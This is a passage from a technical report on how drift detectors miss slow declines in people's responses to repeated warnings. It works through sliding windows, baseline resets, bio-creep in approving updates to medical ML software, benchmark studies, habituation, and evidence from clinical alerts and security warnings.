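Later theory also concentrates on estimation. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) deals with programs that choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs change. It bounds the distance between ADWIN's estimate and the current true mean, for both abrupt and gradual change. That is the right bound for a program choosing its next option, but a safety argument needs a bound on how far the current true mean has moved from the mean at verification. That distance can grow without limit while the estimation error stays small.

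### Comparing one window with the one before it

A simpler detector compares the last w days with the w days before them. Each window is the reference for the next, so the reference is never more than a few weeks old. On a ramp, the expected gap between the two windows' averages is s × w, because their midpoints are w days apart. The standard error of the gap is σ√(2/w).

With 7-day windows in the running example, the expected gap is 0.07 points and its standard error is 0.51. A detector that fires when the newer average is lower by at least three standard errors would do so in about 0.21% of comparisons, against 0.13% if nobody's behaviour had changed. Someone looking at the alarms could not tell whether behaviour had changed.

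Longer windows make drift much easier to detect, because the ratio of the gap to its standard error grows as w^(3/2). The expected gap reaches the three-sigma threshold when w = (3√2 × σ/s)^(2/3), or about 55 days. The table gives figures for several window lengths, for an operator who compares adjacent, non-overlapping windows over 1,000 days, with daily noise fixed at 0.95 points.

| Window | Expected gap | Standard error | Chance of an alarm per comparison | Alarms expected in 1,000 days | Alarms expected with no drift |
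|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.07 points | 0.51 points | 0.21% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 14 days | 0.14 points | 0.36 points | 0.45% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 28 days | 0.28 points | 0.25 points | 2.9% | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 55 days | 0.55 points | 0.18 points | 52% | 8.8 | 0.02 |
| 90 days | 0.90 points | 0.14 points | nearly 100% | 10 | 0.01 |

The 28-day windows are a plausible choice, since four weeks evens out differences between weekdays. They produce about one alarm in the 1,000 days and have a better than one-in-three chance of producing none.

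The one alarm is also misleading. The threshold is 0.76 points, so the detector fires only when chance has exaggerated the true gap of 0.28. When it fires, the measured fall averages about 0.86 points. About half of the exaggeration comes from the newer window being low by chance. That window is the reference for the next comparison, which therefore shows no fall on average. An operator who investigates finds a dip of less than a point that seems to have stopped, when behaviour may have moved six or seven points since verification.

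The data still contain the cumulative drift. Adding all 34 differences, including those that raised no alarm, cancels every average except the first and the last. The sum has an expected value of about 9.5 points and a standard error of 0.25. The detector misses the drift because it tests each difference separately and then discards it.

With 90-day windows the detector fires in almost every comparison, starting on day 180, when the heed rate is 88.2%. But the right length depends on the slope. If the ramp is half as steep, the windows must be 87 days long instead of 55 for the expected gap to reach the threshold. Long windows also bring back the problem that led operators to give up a fixed reference. The threshold for 90-day windows is 0.42 points, so a one-point dip that lasts the summer triggers the detector every year, while with 7-day windows it usually wouldn't. Any detector of this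 kind will miss slow harmful changes if its window length makes it miss slow harmless ones.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove that a scheme for choosing windows can miss some changes however much data it has, because the two windows in every comparison have the same distribution. Two sliding windows can detect a steady ramp with enough data, because the ramp creates a small difference between them. With ten times as many warnings a day, 28-day windows would detect the ramp in most comparisons.

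### New baselines on a schedule

Many operators set a new baseline after an alarm or on fixed dates instead of using a sliding reference. How well this detects slow drift depends on how much behaviour changes between baselines.

The CUSUM with an allowance of half a standard deviation signals after about two months on the ramp, when the heed rate has fallen by around 0.6 points. If the operator responds to each alarm by adopting the current rate as the new reference, the chart restarts and signals again about two months later. Over 1,000 days this produces roughly 16 alarms, each for a fall of 0.6 points. With a fixed reference, the intervals between alarms would shorten as the drift continued. Resetting the reference keeps them from shortening, so the operator loses that clue and ends up accepting, after investigating each one, 16 small falls that together use up the whole tolerance.

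Resetting the baseline every month can suppress alarms. If the operator sets the reference on the first of each month to the average of the previous 30 days, the true rate is about 0.15 points below the reference at the start of the month and 0.45 points below it at the end. This gap stays within the chart's allowance of 0.47 points, so without noise the chart's total would never leave zero. Noise would still trigger occasional alarms, but each would look like an isolated bad spell, and the next baseline would absorb it.

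Annual checks can also miss a slow decline if each check resets the baseline. Suppose the operator measures the heed rate once a year, accepts any fall of up to 5 points since the last check (half the tolerance) and records the new rate as the baseline. The ramp lowers the rate by 3.65 points a year, so the three checks give 86.35%, 82.7% and 79.05%. All three pass, although the last figure is below the 80% minimum in the safety argument. If the operator had compared each result with the original 90%, the second check would have failed with a fall of 7.3 points.

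Retraining a predictive model has the same effect when a monitor tracks the model's errors. A model that predicts the heed rate from last month's data is wrong by the same few tenths of a point every month, so the monitor detects no change.

Retraining is popular because it often works well. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested classifiers on a stream of insect data with incremental drift. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, classified 19.3% of cases correctly when trained only once, at the start, and 58.4% when rebuilt every 500 cases from the latest 500. The best method with a built-in drift detector reached 58.7%. Across 11 streams they found that simple scheduled retraining often did as well as detectors or better, and they ask what a detector is for if keeping data to retrain on works so well. That is a fair question for prediction. A safety argument, however,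 relies on the model that somebody verified, and retraining replaces it. The new model describes current behaviour accurately, but nobody has checked that the argument still holds for that behaviour.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug regulators have long faced a version of this problem. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the latest approved drug, a series of slightly worse drugs can all pass, and the last may be far worse than the first. Trial statisticians call this bio-creep.

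Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same thing would happen with updates to medical software that learns from data. Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved such software only in a locked form and reviewed each update separately. That year it proposed letting manufacturers agree rules in advance and then release updates that met them without further review. Software is much quicker and cheaper to change than a drug, so a manufacturer could release a long series of updates in a short time.

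Feng and colleagues simulated programs that sort patients into two groups, and judged each one by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable compared with a reference model if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. They compared six rules for approving updates:

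- Blind approves everything.
- Fixed approves nothing after the original model.
- Reset tests each update against the latest approved model.
- Baseline tests each update against the original model.
- BAC, for bad approval count, requires an update to be acceptable against every model approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals within a period.
- BABR, for bad approval and benchmark ratios, makes the same comparisons but allows more approvals when the software has demonstrably improved.

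In one simulation they tried to induce bio-creep. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measures swapped roles with each update, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. The table gives averages over 50 runs of each. The number of approved models includes the original.

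| Rule | Steady decline: models approved | Steady decline: final specificity | Decline and improvement: models approved | Decline and improvement: final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 78.7% | 1.0 | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 77.8% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Reset | 9.9 | 71.9% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| BAC | 2.0 | 78.1% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| BABR | 1.9 | 78.2% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
| Blind | not reported | not reported | 99.0 | 71.2% |

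Under steady decline, Reset lost almost 7 points of specificity and slightly more than 7 of sensitivity, although it was meant to reject any loss of more than 5. Baseline, which uses a fixed reference, lost less than a point. Feng and colleagues left Blind out because it always ended with a useless classifier.

When the updates alternated between better and worse, the ranking reversed. Baseline did badly because the original model was weak. Once the software had improved by ten points, almost any later decline still left it acceptable compared with the original, so Baseline approved 43 models and lost part of the gain. Reset had the best average performance over the run. Baseline's final specificity was 74.9%, above the original 69.7%. For a regulator this is a failure, because a patient would rather have the 80% model. A safety argument that needs only the original level would still have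 held, because a fixed reference protects the level that somebody verified but not any later improvement.

BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they keep every reference, old and new, but this makes them slower to adopt improvements. When every update brought a large improvement, their average specificity over the run was 75.3% and 75.7%, against 77.0% for Reset. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that these rules cannot control errors indefinitely without large sacrifices in performance. They suggest that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

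These simulations provide limited evidence about drift in people. The software declined while the patients stayed the same, and in the simulation where Reset failed, the updates were designed to make it fail. However, the annual checks of the heed rate have the same structure. They repeatedly apply a margin that is reasonable for one comparison to a reference that has already moved. Such a rule handles a slow ramp worst because every step is small and in the same direction.

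Feng and colleagues tested BAC on a changing population, where the ranking of the models kept shifting, so an update could look better than its predecessor in one period and worse in the next. BAC's final specificity was 63.2%, compared with 77.2% when the original model was left unchanged. They advise checking that the ranking is fairly constant before using either of their rules.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, addressed a limitation of earlier protections against bio-creep, which limit errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. That is unlikely over long periods, partly because clinicians come to trust or distrust a program as they use it, so the program changes the behaviour it depends on.

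Feng's method, learning to approve, assumes that the data at any time differ from those of the recent past by no more than a set amount. That assumption alone does not prevent slow drift, since the running example would stay within a limit of 0.01 points a day for all 1,000 days. Comparing a rule with the best possible use of the available updates is not enough either because, as Feng points out, even the best could be arbitrarily poor.

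The software can abstain from making a prediction at any time, for a fixed penalty δ (unrelated to ADWIN's δ). Feng proves that the average risk then never exceeds δ plus a chosen margin, as long as the drift stays within the assumed limit. Because δ is never re-estimated from recent data, it gives the method a reference that doesn't move with the drift. In simulations, the method learned to abstain more when performance often dropped and to approve updates quickly when the data were stable.

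The guarantee requires a reliable outcome for every case the method learns from. It covers average risk over the whole period, not the risk on any one day. On the running example's ramp, the heed rate averages 85% over the 1,000 days, five points higher than on the last day.

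## What benchmark tests show about gradual drift

The delays so far come from arithmetic on one clean ramp. Researchers also test detectors on data streams where they know when the drift began, usually because they added it themselves. In most of these tests, gradual drift is harder to detect than abrupt drift, but in one it is easier. All of them use transitions far shorter than the running example's 1,000 days.

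### Drift injected into real data

The 2026 benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues compares 14 detectors on seven real streams of between about 8,600 and 100,000 cases, on subjects such as electricity prices and forest cover. They shuffled each stream to remove any drift it already contained, then injected a single drift at a random point in its second half. They used four kinds of drift:

- Class prior drift drops some cases of one class, so that class becomes rarer.
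- Class swap drift relabels one class as another.
- Feature permutation drift reorders the input variables.
- Feature filtering drift drops every case in which a chosen variable exceeds its earlier median.

In the abrupt version, the change applies to every case from the drift point onwards. In the gradual version, the probability that it applies rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 500 to 2,500 cases, depending on the stream. Each combination ran 50 times with new random choices. Most of the detectors monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. The tree kept learning throughout.

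An alarm counts as correct if it comes after the drift begins and within a set delay after the drift ends. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is roughly the share of drifts that a detector catches. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Cerqueira and colleagues chose each detector's settings for a stream by F1 score on the other six streams, to avoid tuning the detector on its own test data.

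The detectors scored low even on abrupt drift. SEED, which looks for differences between blocks of data in a window, did best overall, with average F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.61 depending on the kind of drift. ADWIN scored between 0.16 and 0.31. Most detectors had even lower median scores on gradual drift, where ADWIN's recall on feature permutation fell from 55% to 10%.

The table gives the average F1 rank of seven of the detectors, first for abrupt and then for gradual drift, with 1 being the best. STEPD compares a classifier's recent accuracy with its overall accuracy, RDDM is a variant of DDM, and GMA (geometric moving average) is an older relative of the EWMA chart.

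| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Class swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 to 5.9 | 2.7 to 2.7 | 3.9 to 5.0 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| STEPD | 3.4 to 5.4 | 3.7 to 2.8 | 4.3 to 5.2 | 2.4 to 2.0 |
| ADWIN | 4.1 to 6.0 | 7.6 to 11.2 | 4.1 to 6.8 | 7.1 to 7.9 |
| CUSUM | 5.6 to 6.3 | 11.9 to 11.9 | 6.1 to 7.3 | 9.2 to 9.7 |
| DDM | 7.3 to 6.1 | 11.4 to 9.4 | 6.0 to 4.7 | 9.9 to 8.1 |
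| RDDM | 6.6 to 4.7 | 10.2 to 6.4 | 7.9 to 6.6 | 9.1 to 5.3 |
| GMA | 9.0 to 3.9 | 7.7 to 6.6 | 8.7 to 6.1 | 7.3 to 4.7 |

DDM, RDDM and GMA all moved up on gradual drift, but not because they detected it well. GMA and RDDM had a recall of at least 99% because they raised alarms almost constantly, and only 7 or 8% of those alarms were correct. The set delay equals the length of the transition in every stream, so the scoring window is twice as long for gradual drift as for abrupt drift and covers about 11% of a stream on average. Alarms at random moments would therefore be correct about 11% of the time, more often than GMA's were.

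GMA still ranked best on gradual feature filtering. Its average precision of 7% and recall of 100% give an F1 score of about 0.13, while SEED's 9% and 19% give about 0.12. An operator would switch off a detector with so many false alarms, so GMA's high rank means only that the other detectors did no better.

### A study with the opposite result

Omar, Bogner and colleagues (2024), in *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?*, measured the energy use and accuracy of seven detectors on five synthetic datasets. Each dataset had an abrupt version and a gradual version with transitions of 1,000 cases. They trained a classifier once on the first 8,500 cases, ran a detector on the classifier's later errors and stopped at the first alarm. They counted an alarm as true if it came between the start and end of a new concept, a span of about 10,000 cases. They also scored how close the true alarms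 came to the start of the drift, with 1 meaning immediate detection.

The HDDM-A and HDDM-W detectors in the table use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average can stray by chance. KSWIN compares recent data with older data using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

| Detector | True alarms, abrupt | True alarms, gradual | Closeness, abrupt | Closeness, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSWIN | 93.0% | 57.0% | 0.998 | 0.804 |
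| HDDM-W | 59.7% | 60.0% | 0.873 | 0.838 |
| ADWIN | 50.7% | 58.3% | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Page-Hinkley | 7.7% | 6.3% | 0.849 | 0.779 |
| HDDM-A | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.679 | 0.734 |
| DDM | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0.711 | 0.679 |
| EDDM | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.365 | 0.435 |

Five of the seven detectors had a better true-alarm rate on gradual drift, and five placed the change less precisely. The paper concludes that detectors generally placed gradual drift more precisely, but its own results contradict this. Only ADWIN's gain in true alarms was sizeable, at 23 of 300 runs. HDDM-W gained one run and EDDM two, while KSWIN lost 108. The 300 runs cover only 30 pairings of dataset and classifier, each repeated ten times to steady the energy measurements.

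Differences in scoring probably explain part of the conflict with Cerqueira and colleagues. Their detectors had at most 2,500 cases after the transition to raise an alarm, while Omar and colleagues allowed roughly 10,000 from the start of the new concept. A detector that reacts late to gradual drift fails under the shorter limit and passes under the longer one. The gradual streams of Omar and colleagues also left less time for false alarms, because the first drift began 1,000 cases after monitoring started, compared with 1,500 in the abrupt streams. That may partly explain why ADWIN gave fewer false alarms on gradual drift (118) than on abrupt drift (136).

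Results also depend on whether the classifier keeps learning. Omar and colleagues left theirs unchanged until the first alarm, and their drift reversed the correct classification, so errors rose sharply and stayed high. For detection, a gradual change of that kind amounts to an abrupt one that happens slightly later. In the other benchmark, the tree kept learning, so its errors could fall again before a detector responded.

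Scoring cannot be the whole explanation. When Cerqueira and colleagues ran 12 detectors on three synthetic generators, the detectors scored higher on gradual drift than on abrupt drift in 32 of the 36 comparisons. On one generator, SEA, ADWIN's F1 score was 0.04 for abrupt drift and 0.54 for gradual. Some of this difference probably reflects the longer scoring window, since the scores of GMA, which raises alarms almost constantly, also roughly doubled or more. Neither study ran its detectors under the other's rules, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

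*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) used a stricter rule, crediting an alarm only if it came within a fixed number of cases after the drift began, however long the transition lasted. Across 16 synthetic and real datasets, the ten detectors generally did worse on gradual drift. The results of the three studies are consistent with gradual drift looking harder to detect when the rules allow less time for it.

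### Longer transitions and the choice of classifier

*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) generated gradual drifts lasting from 500 to 20,000 cases and did not retrain the classifiers. Its error-based results on gradual drift come only from ADWIN and HDDM-W, because DDM, EDDM and HDDM-A had missed abrupt drifts in earlier tests and were dropped.

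The delay before these detectors signalled drift barely changed with the length of the transition, but false alarms increased. At lengths of 10,000 and 20,000 cases, up to 100% of drift-free batches set off an alarm. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues doubted that error-based detectors are usable in practice.

That conclusion may be too harsh. Only two batches in each stream came before the drift, so a few early alarms were enough to produce a rate of 100%. MOA, the software that generated the streams, also blends the old and new distributions along an S-shaped curve. With a very long transition, some cases from the new distribution may arrive before the nominal start of the drift, and an alarm triggered by them would be counted as false.

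The choice of classifier can change which detector scores best. Iovine and colleagues ran ADWIN, CUSUM and DDM on the same gradual stream with three classifiers, and scored them on a measure that favours few false alarms, short delays and few misses. With Naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier), DDM scored best, at 29.6 against 14.2 for CUSUM. With a Hoeffding tree, CUSUM scored 40.4 and DDM only 1.1, because it gave a false alarm about every 1,400 cases.

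A similar effect appears in Cerqueira and colleagues' test on the electricity stream with class swaps. CUSUM's F1 score was 0.60 with one classifier and zero with an adaptive random forest, which replaces trees whose errors rise. They report that detectors ranked in largely the same order across classifiers, which is true of the leading detectors but not of CUSUM or Page-Hinkley.

*The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) explains how an adaptive forest can cause a detector that accumulates evidence to miss a change. After a sudden change, the forest makes more errors and a CUSUM starts to add them up. But the forest also learns from its errors, and if it recovers before the total reaches the threshold, the CUSUM never signals.

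If the error rate jumps by 33 percentage points, the allowance is 1 point and the threshold is 50 errors, the CUSUM total grows by 0.32 per case on average. The forest must therefore keep making errors at that rate for about 156 cases before the total reaches the threshold. In simulations with these settings, the CUSUM detected none of 100 drifts, but it detected 49 when Minato and colleagues prevented the forest from replacing its trees.

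A larger change can be harder to detect because the forest responds to it faster. With a threshold of 25, the CUSUM missed 8% of drifts when the jump was about 33 points and 96% when it was 50 points.

These simulations used only abrupt changes. Slow drift should make the problem worse, because a classifier that keeps learning never falls far enough behind for its errors to exceed the allowance. Benchmarks that use such a classifier are a limited guide to the running example, because a monitor of the heed rate measures people's responses directly, with no classifier adapting in between.

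### What short tests can show about change over years

"Gradual" in these tests means hours, days or at most weeks at the running example's pace of 1,000 warnings a day.

| Test | Length of the transition | Time at 1,000 warnings a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 100 cases | 2.4 hours |
| Omar and colleagues | 1,000 cases | 1 day |
| Cerqueira and colleagues | 500 to 2,500 cases | half a day to 2.5 days |
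| Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues | 500 to 20,000 cases | half a day to 20 days |
| Running example | 1,000,000 warnings | 1,000 days |

Ross and colleagues tested their EWMA method on a stream in which the probability that a label was switched rose from 0 to 1 over 100 observations. They left out two standard datasets that drift continually because they expected none of the compared methods to perform well on them. That is reasonable for a method aimed at abrupt change, but continual drift is the case that matters for a model of people that nobody rechecks.

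Tests of incremental drift are rarer. Cerqueira and colleagues exclude it. Iovine and colleagues include incremental streams among their insect datasets but mainly compare abrupt with gradual drift when discussing the results. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) tests incremental changes that grow for 30 time steps, reach between 1 and 3 standard deviations of the noise, and then stop. Even the smallest grows by about 0.033 standard deviations per step, roughly three times the daily slope of the running example.

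Running the same benchmarks with longer transitions would not be enough, because the scoring rules would also need to change. Cerqueira and colleagues count any alarm during the transition as correct. Over a 1,000-day transition, the 871 rule would get credit in about 84% of trials from false alarms alone. An alarm on day 999 would also count, although by then the heed rate has almost reached 80% and the operator has one day to respond. A useful score would record how much of the tolerance remained when the alarm came and subtract the alarms expected by chance.

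Shuffling also makes the tests easier by breaking up seasons, holidays and runs of similar days, the patterns that cause a fixed reference to raise false alarms. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that their tests assume the correct answer arrives immediately after each prediction. Over several years of real monitoring, false alarms would probably be more common and the data less complete than in these tests.

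The benchmarks give little basis for predicting how long a detector would take to notice a change that unfolds over years. They do show that success on abrupt drift is a poor guide to success on gradual drift. In one study, KSWIN found 93% of the abrupt changes almost immediately, but only 57% of the gradual ones, which took place over 1,000 cases. The study provides no evidence about how KSWIN would handle a transition over a million cases.

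### Is drift detection a well-posed problem?

Gower-Winter and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they call the window dilemma. In a changing stream, every observation may come from a slightly different distribution, leaving the analyst with only one observation from each. To compare two moments, the analyst has to pool the observations around each into a window, and the result depends on where the windows begin and end. An alarm shows that the two chosen samples differ, but not that the process changed at that point or by that amount.

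Analysts can rarely check whether an alarm was right, because nobody knows when drift occurred in most real streams. Researchers often use accuracy as a substitute. If a classifier does better when it resets after each alarm, they take this as evidence that the alarms were correct. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this affirming the consequent, because frequent alarms cause frequent retraining on recent data, which can improve accuracy whether or not the alarms matched real changes. Cerqueira and colleagues agree that this approach confuses detection quality with classifier accuracy, so they inject their own drifts. But how realistic those drifts are depends on how they were designed.

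In experiments on the incremental insect stream, which has six classes, Naive Bayes alone classified 46.5% of cases correctly. Resetting it whenever DDM signalled a change raised accuracy to 52.5%, and using ADWIN instead gave 52.6%. Resetting it every 60 cases, without any detector, lowered accuracy to 39.2%.

The detectors were more accurate here than resetting every 60 cases. But those resets leave about ten examples per class to learn from, so their poor result may be due more to the short interval than to resetting on a schedule. The random forest that did well on the same stream was retrained on 500 cases at a time. On the electricity stream, the same 60-case resets gave Naive Bayes 86.3% accuracy, ahead of DDM at 82.4% and ADWIN at 82.3%. Neither result shows how many of the detectors' alarms corresponded to a change in the insects.

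The objection is strongest against a detector that must determine whether drift has happened, with no reference date or minimum size. In the running example, the answer is yes from the first day, which is not useful. A safety argument depends on the narrower question of whether the heed rate is still at least 80%, which an operator can check by measuring it. As calculated earlier, a month's average is typically within a few tenths of a point of the current rate. The window still affects the estimate, but by far less than the 10-point tolerance, and the operator doesn't need to know when the drift began.

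## How responses to repeated signals decline

In the running example, the heed rate falls by the same amount every day, but people's responses to a repeated signal usually fall quickly at first and then level off. A detector's chance of catching the decline therefore depends partly on how long people have been receiving the signal when monitoring begins.

### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated signal. Thompson and Spencer set out its main features in 1966, and Rankin and colleagues updated the definition in 2009. *Habituation to pain*, a review of experiments, explains that the updated definition excludes declines caused by tired muscles or dulled senses. Habituation is reversible, which distinguishes it from fatigue, according to *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*.

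*Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* and *Learning in Plants* list the features in similar terms. These matter most for a monitor:

- With repetition, the response falls towards a floor.
- After a pause without the signal, it recovers at least partly.
- Frequent signals make it fall faster.
- After several rounds of decline and recovery, each new decline is faster or deeper.
- Habituation to one signal carries over to similar signals.

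Recovery can mislead whoever checks the model, because the heed rate in the week after a long shutdown will probably be higher than it was before the shutdown or will be a month later. Switching a warning off for a while to win back people's attention may also work less well each time.

### The shape of the decline

*Learning in Plants* describes habituation as a negative exponential function of the number of times the signal occurs. If signals arrive at a steady rate, the heed rate on day t is

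h(t) = f + (h₀ − f) × e^(−t/τ),

where h₀ is the rate at the start, f is the floor and τ is a time constant. After τ days, about 63% of the total fall has happened. The slope on any day is the distance still to fall divided by τ, so it shrinks as the rate nears the floor. Not every decline fits this curve (*Habituation to pain* says that the change may also be linear), but it is a reasonable first model. Because the number of repetitions drives the decline, someone who gets ten warnings a day should move along the curve about ten times as fast as someone who gets one.

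Suppose everyone in the running example is new to the warnings, and the heed rate falls from 90% towards a floor of 78% with a time constant of 60 days.

| Day | Heed rate | Slope, points a day | Fall over the next week, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 85.3% | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 82.4% | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 108 | 80.0% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 180 | 78.6% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 360 | 78.0% | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

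The rate initially falls 20 times as fast as in the original ramp and reaches the 80% limit on day 108 instead of day 1,000. By day 180 it is falling at the same speed as in the original ramp, but it has only 0.6 points left to fall.

A detector that compares each week with the week before gives an alarm when the average falls by at least about 1.5 points. The underlying decline is smaller than that even in the first weeks, so an alarm occurs only when random variation makes the measured drop larger. On average, the detector gives about one alarm before day 108, most likely in the first five weeks, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that it gives none. After day 108, there is almost no decline left to detect.

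### Models verified on new users

Designers often have to verify a model before a system has any experienced users. In this variant, the measured heed rate averages 89.1% over the first ten days, which is accurate for those days. A CUSUM that uses 89.1% as a fixed reference, with the earlier allowance of 0.5 and threshold of 5, signals within a week of the end of verification.

The alarm comes when operators expect early problems, so they may well wait for the figures to settle before setting a baseline. If they use the 30 days up to day 180, they record 78.8%. That is a good estimate of current behaviour, and the figure will hardly change afterwards, so any alarms from detectors that use it will be false. But the safety argument failed on day 108, and these detectors will miss the failure because the new baseline already includes the whole loss.

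Verifying the model on people who have used the system for several months avoids overestimating how well people respond after long use. The model then describes behaviour near the floor, where responses have mostly stopped declining, and newcomers respond better than it predicts. For warnings, this errs on the safe side. The overall response rate also depends on how quickly people join and leave. A new system has no experienced users, so the designers have to find them on a similar system or run a long trial.

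### Alerts to clinicians

In hospitals, alert fatigue is clinicians' tendency to dismiss computer alerts when they get too many or too many irrelevant ones. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, tested whether responses fall with repeated exposure. For 36 weeks, an electronic record system alerted doctors to patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial.

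According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, 178 doctors received 907 alerts and responded to about 50% of them at first. The response rate then fell by 2.7% every two weeks and was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Some later papers give the fall as 2.7% a week, which can't be right, because compounding it over 36 weeks would leave a rate of 19%, well below the reported range. A fall of 2.7% every two weeks would leave about 31%.

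The rate at which doctors referred patients to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. The alerts were meant to prompt referrals, so a monitor that counted only responses would have understated the decline.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found no such decline over time. They studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City, using records from January 2010 to June 2013 that included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. They compared two explanations for alert fatigue, cognitive overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they can sort into useful and useless, and desensitisation, in which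 an alert loses its effect the longer people have been seeing it.

The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. These are comparisons between clinicians, so they don't prove that extra reminders caused the difference.

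Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking monthly acceptance rates for six new reminders among 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. For two others, acceptance rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly. The remaining three showed no clear pattern.

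Six reminders are a small sample. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. Since habituation carries over to similar signals, acceptance of a new reminder may have started near its lowest level. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure could have hidden an effect.

Overload and desensitisation have different consequences for detection. If overload is the cause, responses drop fairly abruptly when the organisation adds alerts, and operators can look up what changed that week. Desensitisation can reduce responses without any triggering event.

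### Security warnings

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, note that earlier research relied on single sessions, often with far more warnings than people meet in ordinary life. They instead ran a field experiment over 15 weekdays. Each day, students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers had built, which showed a permission warning before each installation. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and used a quiz to check that they knew the four.

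The analysis covers 102 students, who each saw about five warnings a day. Just over a third of the warnings listed a risky permission. Among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, the rate of rejecting risky apps fell from 87% to 55%. Among the other 47, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example through colour or animation, it fell from 87% to 76%.

Students were more likely to reject a risky app after a day or more without warnings. In the fitted model, this recovery offset the effect of about 29 further warnings, but it didn't stop the overall decline.

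It is less clear whether the steepest decline came first. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop in the response of the brain's visual areas at only the second exposure to a warning, followed by smaller decreases. But behaviour need not follow attention so closely. Vance and colleagues modelled the odds of rejecting a risky app as falling by a constant proportion with each warning. For warnings that never changed, their model implies that the decline in the chance of rejection speeds up, from about 0.3 percentage points per warning at the start to 0.7 at the end. That shape comes largely from the choice of model, and three weeks may be too short to reach a floor.

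Habituation may also stop people from noticing when a message changes. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), who showed people the same dialogue box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. If a new, more urgent warning looks like the old one, people may respond to it at the same reduced rate from the start.

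### Would a weekly comparison have caught these declines?

The earlier formula for the minimum length of two adjacent windows requires a slope and a daily noise level. Both can be calculated from the published figures if responses are independent and the decline is roughly linear. In the table, a week means seven days for the clinical alerts and five weekdays for the security warnings.

| Study | Fall | Slope per day | Responses per day | Expected weekly gap | Standard error of the gap | Window needed |
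|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embi and Leonard | 50% to about 35% in 36 weeks | 0.06 points | 3.6 | 0.4 points | 14 points | 151 days |
| Vance and colleagues, unchanging warnings | 87% to 55% in 15 weekdays | 2.3 points | 97 | 11 points | 2.9 points | 4 weekdays |
| Vance and colleagues, changing warnings | 87% to 76% in 15 weekdays | 0.8 points | 83 | 3.9 points | 2.7 points | 8 weekdays |

A weekly comparison had no realistic chance of detecting the decline that Embi and Leonard measured. The formula requires two 151-day windows, which together are longer than the study. Comparing the first half of the study with the second would have given a gap of about 2.3 standard errors, which suggests a decline but would not trigger a three-sigma alarm. Even with a higher volume of 1,000 alerts a day and the same slope, a weekly comparison would signal less than 1% of the time, although windows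 of about 23 days would be long enough.

The unchanging security warnings are the opposite case. A comparison of the first two weeks would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the decline, but only at the end of the second week, when the rejection rate had already fallen by about 20 points. With the running example's tolerance of 10 points, the argument would have failed around the end of the first week.

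The changing warnings worked better, but the decline in responses to them was harder to detect. The rejection rate fell by 11 points in three weeks, more than the running example's whole tolerance, yet each weekly comparison had only about a 6% chance of raising an alarm. A design that slows habituation can therefore make a decline too slow for a weekly comparison to detect reliably. The design is still worth having, but it needs a longer comparison window or a fixed reference.

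### How Google measured advertisement blindness

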